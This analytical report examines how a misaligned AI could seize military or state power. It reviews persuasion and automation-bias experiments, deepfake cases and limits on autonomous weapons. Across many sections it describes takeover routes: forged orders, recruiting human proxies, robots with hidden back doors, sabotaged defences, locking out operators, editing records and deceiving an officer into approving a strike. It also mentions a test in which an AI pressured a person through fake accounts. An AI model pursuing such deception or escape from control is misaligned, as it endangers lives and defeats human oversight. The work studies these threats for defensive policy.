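The machines can also produce far more solutions than people can check. In the previous experiment, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Some of the errors were subtle, and people need more expertise to catch such errors, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

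These were honest mistakes. A misaligned staff system could give excellent advice for years and save its deception for one important decision. Wilcox and Metcalf open with a similar fictional scene. An AI that has been right all week gives an exhausted officer sixty seconds to authorise a strike, and she suspects that an adversary is baiting NATO into firing first. She cannot check because jamming has cut off the unit on the ground.

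### How persuasive would an AI have to be?

An AI would mainly need access to communication channels to send forged orders and false reports, but it would need persuasion to win over leaders and recruits. People who write about AI takeover disagree about how much an AI could achieve through persuasion.

In his Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky lists human allies among several means an AI could use. His argument doesn't require the AI to be a brilliant persuader, because an AI running many copies of itself could approach a great many people and would need only some of them to agree. An AI could therefore probably find helpers, but it is less clear that it could find ones who command soldiers.

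Some participants in these debates would leave robots out of takeover scenarios, because robots take a long time to manufacture in large numbers, while software can do office work or keep people company as soon as somebody runs it. This is a good argument about how an AI might first gain influence, but it is less convincing about how the AI would keep power, since the soldiers and technicians it relied on could still change their minds.

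*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI only modestly better than the best human persuaders could take over a country. A friend of the writer objected that people, unlike computers being hacked, notice that something strange is happening and push back. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took power anyway, and that an AI could pick a human proxy with similar ambitions and help that person do the same. The dictators of the twentieth century could order their subjects to build whatever they wanted, including, in Stalin's case, an atomic bomb. Through such a proxy, an AI could order people to build whatever it needed to stop depending on them.

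One objection is that these men were lucky. Lenin, for example, failed for years before a war gave him his chance. The essay answers that an AI can wait too, and can back many proxies at once and drop those who get nowhere. But each abandoned proxy knows something about who was helping, and a few might talk. The examples also come only from winners, and the essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. History therefore shows that persuasion can win an army, but not that anyone could rely on it to do so.

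As evidence that AI can already manipulate people, the essay cites "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users develop delusions and sometimes ruin their lives. But leading a vulnerable person into delusion is much easier than steering a general towards a chosen goal. The essay acknowledges that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that better models will affect others too.

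In the comments, readers also questioned how persuasive an AI would be. Persuasion has long mattered for human survival and reproduction, so evolution may have made humans unusually good at it, and AI might surpass people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. Persuasion also involves more than words. The cult leader Charles Manson, for example, used drugs and power games on his followers. One reader replied that an AI could persuade a charismatic person to help, which would make up for its lack of a body but add another human who could betray the plan.

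Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks potential victims could use AI to defend themselves. His 2025 essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI wins the trust of its makers and the American government and later kills almost everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

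Buterin calls doom by super-persuasion "far from a slam-dunk". He wants people to get their information from more varied sources, and to have a loyal AI on their own device that warns them of manipulation. An app in Taiwan already does a simple version of this by checking messages for rumours and suspicious links. The personal AI could be slightly less intelligent than the persuader, because the target would no longer face the persuader alone. Buterin admits that giving everyone a personal AI in a short time would be very difficult, but he thinks protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

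Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario nobody could supply a trustworthy defender. The leading company has absorbed or outpaced its American rivals. Its Chinese competitor has raced just as hard and also has a misaligned AI, and American leaders wouldn't trust that AI even if it were aligned. Another commenter adds that if the best AIs were all cooperating against people, they could supply defences that didn't work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI psychosis before the problem appeared.

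Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, is more hopeful. He asks why misaligned AIs would side with one another when any of them could inform on the rest. People can offer rewards backed by law, which makes them more credible partners than an AI that plans to break it. To test for sabotage, he suggests that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for their own list, and be suspicious if the AI had missed a very good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that suspicion would lead to action, because a slow or half-hearted effort by the AI would look much like an honest difference of opinion. Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote the study, expects that very capable AIs could eventually make accusations against one another that people couldn't judge.

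The critics are right that a defender is useful only if it is loyal. Their case is strongest when one developer is far ahead, or when every available AI is misaligned. The Pentagon currently has several suppliers, which helps with the first problem but less with the second, because companies use similar training methods and data, so their models could share faults.

Buterin's proposal is more promising for the narrower job of checking whether an intelligence summary matches the original reports. An AI that does only this doesn't have to win an argument with a superintelligence, so an older, weaker model might be good enough. But neither kind of defender would do much to prevent open recruitment, because a willing recruit can switch the defender off.

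### Persuading people to build the robots

An AI might also use people to end its dependence on them. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade anyone but could not keep civilisation running by itself. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and then take over. Cold Takes describes people manufacturing large numbers of robots with hidden back doors that let AIs take control. Some of these people would help the AIs knowingly and others unknowingly.

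In this mixed case, the AI needs access to the officials who set budgets and choose suppliers. The Pentagon is already trying to buy far more drones, and an AI that wanted a robot army would only have to encourage a trend like that and discourage precautions. No soldier would receive an illegal order until the robots were ready, and by then the AI would no longer need soldiers.

The main mistake people would have to make is trusting the AI, and they would have to keep making it for years while factories were built and weapons tested. Until delivery, a parliament could still cancel the purchase or divide it among several suppliers. Kokotajlo accepts that the United States could build up its arms in a way that withstands a misaligned leading AI. He expects that it wouldn't, because doing so would slow the country down in a race with China, its leaders would already trust the AI, and the AI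 would lobby against the idea.

A limit on military automation could stop this plan even if the persuasion worked, unless the AI also persuaded officials to abandon the limit. Officials would have few warning signs because, as the commenter who described the plan pointed out, people would probably also rush to deploy robots if alignment really had been solved.

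## How easily are officers and officials misled by AI, as far as tests show?

In late 2025, experienced military planners at a NATO exercise ordered military action because of a single fabricated news video, even though they had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat. If officers generally behave like this, an AI would have little trouble getting soldiers to act for it. But researchers who tested soldiers one at a time have mostly found them slow to follow a machine's advice, even when it was right.

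### The NATO exercise

Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* describes an exercise for two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the Communications and Information Agency, which wanted to know how AI-made content affects military planners. The planners received trustworthy analysis and data mixed with hostile AI tools and *deepfakes*, which are realistic AI-made video, audio or images. Under time pressure, they "repeatedly ignored accurate reporting" in favour of the deepfake video.

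Rauschenbach works for Reality Defender, which made the deepfakes for the exercise and sells software that detects them. The company doesn't give the number of planners or mention a control group, and NATO doesn't appear to have published its own account. The trade press has added little, since Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies on the company's post.

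The test had no control group that read the same reports without seeing the video, so it is hard to tell whether the planners would have attacked anyway, perhaps because people at a military exercise expect a war to break out. It is also unclear whether AI mattered much, since a video staged with actors might have worked as well. Rauschenbach concludes that armed forces urgently need automatic deepfake detection. But the planners' mistake was to trust one news clip over several verified reports, and they could have made the same mistake with a genuine but misleading clip.

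People were deceiving soldiers at exercises before generative AI worked well. Protothema's *NATO researchers used social media to learn details of a military exercise* (2019) reports that NATO-affiliated researchers used fake social media accounts to infiltrate an ally's exercise and manipulate troops, without much difficulty. NATO now rehearses for deception that uses AI, and FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) describes a three-day exercise in Poland that combined cyberattacks on infrastructure with AI-generated disinformation.

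### How much a conversation changes people's minds

Published experiments on persuasion give far more detail, though they tested ordinary British adults and not officers. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first.

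The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This suggests that an AI could shift an officer's opinions without private information about them, although the experiments used details such as age and political party, not material for blackmail.

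In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. An AI also wouldn't need to be especially large to be persuasive. When the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies, a small open model improved from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

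*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters and a group of professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their work. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

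| Persuader | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this produced no statistically clear improvement. The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached group. A staff officer who reads AI-written analysis all day therefore gives an AI much more opportunity to persuade than a commander who receives a two-line message.

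Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many inaccurate claims the partner had made. But they had only a few minutes and no reason to check. An intelligence analyst has training and other sources, and the experiment didn't test how much those would help.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier study had found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Winning over a president for years would require a more lasting effect. But an AI adviser could talk to the president every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated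 conversations as a question for future research.

### From changing an opinion to obeying an order

A 13-point change in opinion is a poor guide to how many soldiers would obey an order. Supporting a policy in a survey carries no risk, whereas an officer who helps to arrest lawmakers risks prison and has to act in front of colleagues who may object. Such an officer could agree with everything an AI said about parliament and still refuse the order, as some of Yoon's own appointees may have done in Seoul. A forged order, on the other hand, may not require persuasion at all.

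A third study by the same group, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured what people did as well as what they thought. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

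The researchers found no correlation between changing opinions and producing action. Supplying lots of facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The most effective strategy let the model mix techniques, such as asking for small commitments first and helping people plan the next step. Signing increased mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. If officers are similar, an AI would do better to look for a commander who already despises parliament than to try to convert a loyal one.

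The researchers acknowledge that they tested only actions that require little of people, such as signing a petition, so the results may not carry over to drastic actions such as occupying a parliament. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, three times the increase that professional canvassers achieved. When participants received another bonus four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

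All these participants were also paid for their attention, and their human persuaders were strangers. A general can ask a colleague of twenty years about an AI's argument, and nobody has tested whether the AI would still be more persuasive than that colleague.

### Do officers defer to machines?

An AI on a military staff could mislead officers with little persuasion if they accepted its output out of habit. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the newest experiment on this, was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of software that recommends targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

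Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limits. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested one limit, that soldiers may be more careful when researchers are watching.

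The result is reassuring about AI that makes mistakes, but less so about AI that deceives deliberately. A deceptive AI could attribute its claims to a human source if officers trust those more, and it could invent details if details make officers trust it as much as a person. The participants also knew which recommendations came from a machine, which an AI trying to manipulate them would often hide.

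Another recent experiment measured how often people follow wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and used features such as tail shape to decide whether they were friendly. After most answers, the researchers gave the cadet a recommendation, which they said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let the cadet change the answer. They chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

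On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model. The cadets made these mistakes even though they could check the answer by eye.

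Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible when tests are reliable, but it would also help a misaligned system that had behaved well in its tests, like the one that controlled Halvia's robot garrison.

The researchers think that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't show it. The civilians answered in 2022, before most of them could have used a modern chatbot. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and they had done better in the practice rounds, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The experiment also didn't test whether officers fail to act when a system raises no alarm, a mistake that a deceptive AI could exploit by leaving something out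 of a summary.

When the AI was right, both groups also failed to switch in about 45 per cent of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust, because people may keep an answer out of confidence in it. But rejecting good advice can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues mention the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's computer correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the identification.

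Australian researchers found that AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainees to play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of an AI vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees seem to have relied on what they could see. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Also, officers who read about a distant plot have only the report to judge by.

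Evidence about senior officers is thinner. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. These officers are closer to the people an AI would need to influence, but their survey answers may not match what they would do in a crisis.

The civilian figures in the West Point study come from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers more vulnerable than no course.

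None of the systems in these experiments had a long record of being right, which could matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The cadets had no time to build trust in their adviser, since it was wrong at random from the start.

### Deciding at machine speed

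Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that people will defer to AI because AI-enabled warfare will produce decisions faster than anyone can consider them. As a queue builds up, the officers responsible for it may bundle many small recommendations into one approval, accept recommendations without the required checks, or change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The machine then makes most of the decisions that are officially made by a human.

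Hill and Gerras offer an argument, not an experiment. Their main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select people to bomb in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

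Even if the Lavender story is wrong, the argument is plausible. The cadets had only seconds to identify each aircraft, but there were only ten aircraft. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, an officer who carefully questions the first ten recommendations may approve the next three hundred in batches, and an AI would need to hide only one false target in a batch. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test whether officers' scrutiny declines in this way.

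Hill and Gerras use the argument to support a different conclusion, that weapons able to kill without a human decision are probably inevitable because people slow the system down. An army that took this view would leave its officers out of the decision, which would protect them from manipulation but make the replacement route easier.

### Impersonation outside the laboratory

Criminals and governments already use AI to impersonate people in authority, with mixed results. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It spread on social media, but Zelensky's office, which had warned of such fakes before the war, immediately disowned it (Brookings 2023). The attempt failed. The order was astonishing, the video was public, and Zelensky was able to respond.

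Later fakes of this kind have mostly aimed at public opinion. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025) describes Russian TikTok videos that showed invented mass surrenders near the town of Pokrovsk, apparently to demoralise Ukrainians. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership* (2026) reports that Nigeria's armed forces disowned a deepfake of their leaders in June 2026. The OECD's monitor has found no harm from the video so far.

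People who receive a fake message privately have less help in spotting it. In June 2025, someone imitated the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

A fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 was more successful. An employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first message, but the familiar faces on the call were convincing. Unlike in the Zelensky video, the request was for something the employee could do as part of the job, and the real executive couldn't deny it because they didn't know about the call.

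Public cases are a biased sample because they include only deceptions that someone discovered. A company that loses $25 million will notice, but a ministry might never find out that one report in a thousand was false.

People controlled the fakes in all these cases, but in a 2026 UK test, an AI model itself used fake accounts to pressure a person.

### Deceiving a whole command

No published experiment has tested whether a capable AI could deceive a whole military command over weeks or months. Such an AI would have its own goal, answer officers' questions, learn whom they trusted and change its story when someone became suspicious. In the automation-bias experiments, researchers fixed the false advice in advance and each participant decided alone. The West Point survey took about 12 minutes. The persuasion experiments let an AI adapt its arguments, but a typical conversation with the AI that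 beat experts lasted about 14 minutes. Those experiments ended in May 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

The NATO exercise came closest, because its planners had to weigh conflicting sources. But its verified reports were accurate, so the planners could have reached the right answer by believing them. An AI inside a headquarters might write the reports as well as supply the video.

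A command might be harder to deceive than its individual members, because any one of them might have a separate source. But colleagues can catch one another's mistakes only if their information is independent. Before the Minab strike, several specialists evidently trusted the same outdated database. If everyone in a headquarters relies on the same AI for summaries, an officer who asks a colleague to confirm a false report may hear it again.

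## What do limits on autonomous weapons prevent, and what do they miss?

No treaty restricts autonomous weapons as a class. Most existing limits are rules that governments have set for their own forces or companies have set for their customers, and which they can usually change. Diplomats in Geneva and legislators in Washington are working on firmer rules. Almost all of these efforts concern how a weapon selects its targets, so they would hinder an AI takeover only where they also kept armed machines from replacing soldiers.

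### The Geneva talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members agreed in 2013 to take up the subject, and by 2026 a group of government experts had drawn up "elements for an instrument" that could have served as the basis for a treaty. The convention's review conferences meet only once every five years. Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted the one that opened on 16 November 2026 to order a year of negotiations on a protocol, an addition to the convention, that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

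The conference ended on 21 November with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. But the 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Mother Jones (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia.

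The ICRC's proposal to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people would probably do more against the replacement route than any other idea discussed around the conference. Machines that occupy a parliament have to be able to threaten the people inside, so the ban would cover them. The Harpy, which attacks radar transmitters, would remain legal.

Even this ban would have gaps. The convention covers armed conflicts but not riots and other internal disturbances, so a protocol with the same scope might not apply to robots policing their own country's capital in peacetime. And an AI overthrowing a government will ignore a rule about how it may use weapons, so the ban would help only if armies had already decided not to buy machines they couldn't lawfully use.

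The White House said that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in November 2024, had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement can make it embarrassing for the United States or China to automate a launch decision openly, but it gives neither country a way to check on the other. Security experts from both countries have called for guardrails on military AI more generally, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

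### The Pentagon's own rules

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the military's main rules on autonomous weapons. The department issued the first version in 2012. The directive binds only the department, so a police force could buy armed robots without following it.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, on conditions. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Just Security points out, this phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. They have to verify, among other things,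 that:

- the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions;
- trained operators can switch its functions on and off;
- its design includes protection against tampering and hacking;
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.

A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or mission requires a new review.

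Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. The stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a letter announced by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

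Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point study, was the Pentagon official in charge of the previous update. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says he isn't especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is reasonable for malfunctions, but an army that cared only about reliability would have bought the robots in Halvia's capital, which were reliable until the night they closed the bridges.

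### What Congress might add

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law and add to it. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive, but would need Congress to change the law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and they would need enough data to monitor what it was doing. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

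The draft would bar the military from letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI in choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the committee was not trying to slow automation. Much of its language comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Under an exemption in that bill, the defence secretary could deploy a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, provided that no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

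The draft's provisions on shutdown and manual control matter most for preventing a takeover. If Halvia's general staff could have cut power to the robots at the bridges, the AI would have lost them within minutes. But this works only if the switch doesn't depend on software that the AI controls. An AI that controls the robots' operating system can block any stop command sent through it. Similarly, records are much less useful to investigators if the system that keeps them can also edit them.

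The rules may never become law. The House passed its own defence bill in July, with a simpler section that mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed that month by 50 to 46, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that the chamber had not taken up the bill by mid-November. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats take control of both chambers that day, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the rules could well return.

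### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also limit what its customers do with its AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that suppliers let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering its model removed from military systems. Liang describes the Pentagon's actions as coercive and unprecedented against a prominent American technology firm.

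The refusal did little directly to limit weapons. It bound only one supplier, which could not check what its customer did, and the customer could turn to others. It also left the manipulation route open, because Anthropic's terms allowed staff work. During the dispute, American forces reportedly used Claude in the campaign against Iran.

The dispute had a larger political effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate's draft rules to it. Law is also a better place for such limits than a contract, because a supplier able to enforce its terms on an army, for instance by switching off the software in the army's weapons, could also help with a coup. So could an AI that had taken control of the supplier's systems.

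### Checking compliance

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person or software chooses its targets. This may be unclear even after an attack. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that had hunted convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Outsiders who can't agree on what drones did in a past battle will find it even harder to certify what thousands of drones in storage would do.

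The requirement that a person approve each strike often exists only in the operating instructions, as with Anduril's Altius drones. An army that bought such drones could truthfully declare that a person approves every strike, show inspectors the operator's console, and later remove the operator's role with a software update. An AI that had taken over the drones could make the same change.

If Halvia and its larger neighbour agreed to inspect each other's software, each would be showing its most likely enemy how to jam and hack its weapons. The inspectors would need assurance that every machine ran the code they had seen and would keep running it after they left. They would also have to judge the AI model itself, and they could not tell what goal it was pursuing by reading its code.

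Physical limits are much easier to check. If a rule requires the capital's garrison to be human, a journalist with a camera could probably spot a violation. Inspectors could count robots in depots, visit factories, or confirm that a gun won't fire unless someone turns a key that no software can turn. None of these checks requires understanding an AI model. But they suit rules about how many machines an army has and where it keeps them, while diplomats have spent most of their time on rules about how a machine selects a target.

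A government can inspect its own weapons without a treaty, and these inspections may matter more than foreign ones for preventing takeover. In Halvia, for example, the danger came from the country's own robots. Domestic inspectors could take the machines apart without worrying about revealing secrets to an enemy, but they might lack expertise and staff.

The United States has this problem already. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their projects' requirements didn't match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and that three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The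 division that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts.

The survey suggests that few people are available to notice if someone breaks Directive 3000.09, though it isn't evidence that anyone has. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are softer than the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Senate draft would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

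### Force that the rules don't count

The directive doesn't limit how much force a single controller can command. Officials review a type of weapon, and once they approve it, the military can buy any number without another review. Under the Coons–Reed bill, approval of one system would also cover any "substantially similar variant".

Manufacturers advertise that one person can control many weapons. Anduril describes its drones as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". This can satisfy a rule requiring human supervision if the operator can watch the team and call it off. But an AI would need to deceive, impersonate or lock out only that operator to take control of the whole team, whereas each soldier in a group of a hundred might refuse an order.

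The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or any other autonomous system that is not a weapon, and the Coons–Reed bill has similar exemptions. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to prevent a robot from shooting the wrong person. But people in unarmed jobs can obstruct a coup, as Colonel Kim did in Seoul, and an army could replace all of them with software and still comply.

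Some companies promise "agentic" systems that plan and carry out many steps of an operation, and Just Security notes that these don't clearly fit the Pentagon's categories. The Coons–Reed bill would require officials to review "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so the reviews could cover software that plans operations. But the bill also exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, and lawyers could argue about which provision takes precedence.

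Another bill on human judgement, before the U.S. Congress, defines the use of force narrowly, as "kinetic" force against a target, which means physical force such as bullets and explosions. That definition wouldn't cover silencing the army's radios, which may have been the AI's most useful act on the night of the takeover in Halvia.

Most of these omissions follow from the drafters' aim, which was to prevent unlawful or accidental killing. The rules suit that aim. A review that makes a weapon harder to hack or easier to switch off also helps against takeover. But a government could follow every rule on targeting and still give one AI system control of its capital city.

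### The deceived approver

Rules that require human judgement have a further weakness, because the person who judges may be working from false information.

Suppose that Halvia bans fully autonomous weapons, and its drones strike only targets that an officer has selected. An AI working for the air force wants to kill a general who has begun to suspect it. It adds the general's country house to a list of sites used by foreign saboteurs, supporting the entry with invented phone intercepts and a real photograph of trucks in the yard. The officer on duty reads the file, questions the evidence, gets a convincing answer and approves the strike. The strike complies with the ban because a person selected the target. Any records the law requires will show that the officer took care and made a reasonable decision.

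The American directive would class these drones as semi-autonomous. Under its definition, a semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones selected, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. Such weapons don't need the senior review. The software that determines what an operator sees before choosing a target may therefore get much less scrutiny than weapons that select targets on their own.

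People also approved the strike on the school in Minab, though nobody had deceived them, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the school. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Assigning responsibility this way determines whom to punish after a mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely and wouldn't deter an AI that was trying to bring about the strike.

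A ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons has the same gap. It would stop an army from connecting a model directly to the missiles, which is well worth doing. But a president who sees a convincing false report of incoming missiles can still order a launch, and the ban wouldn't apply because a human made the decision. Preventing that requires independent warning systems, such as satellites and radars whose data don't pass through the same software.

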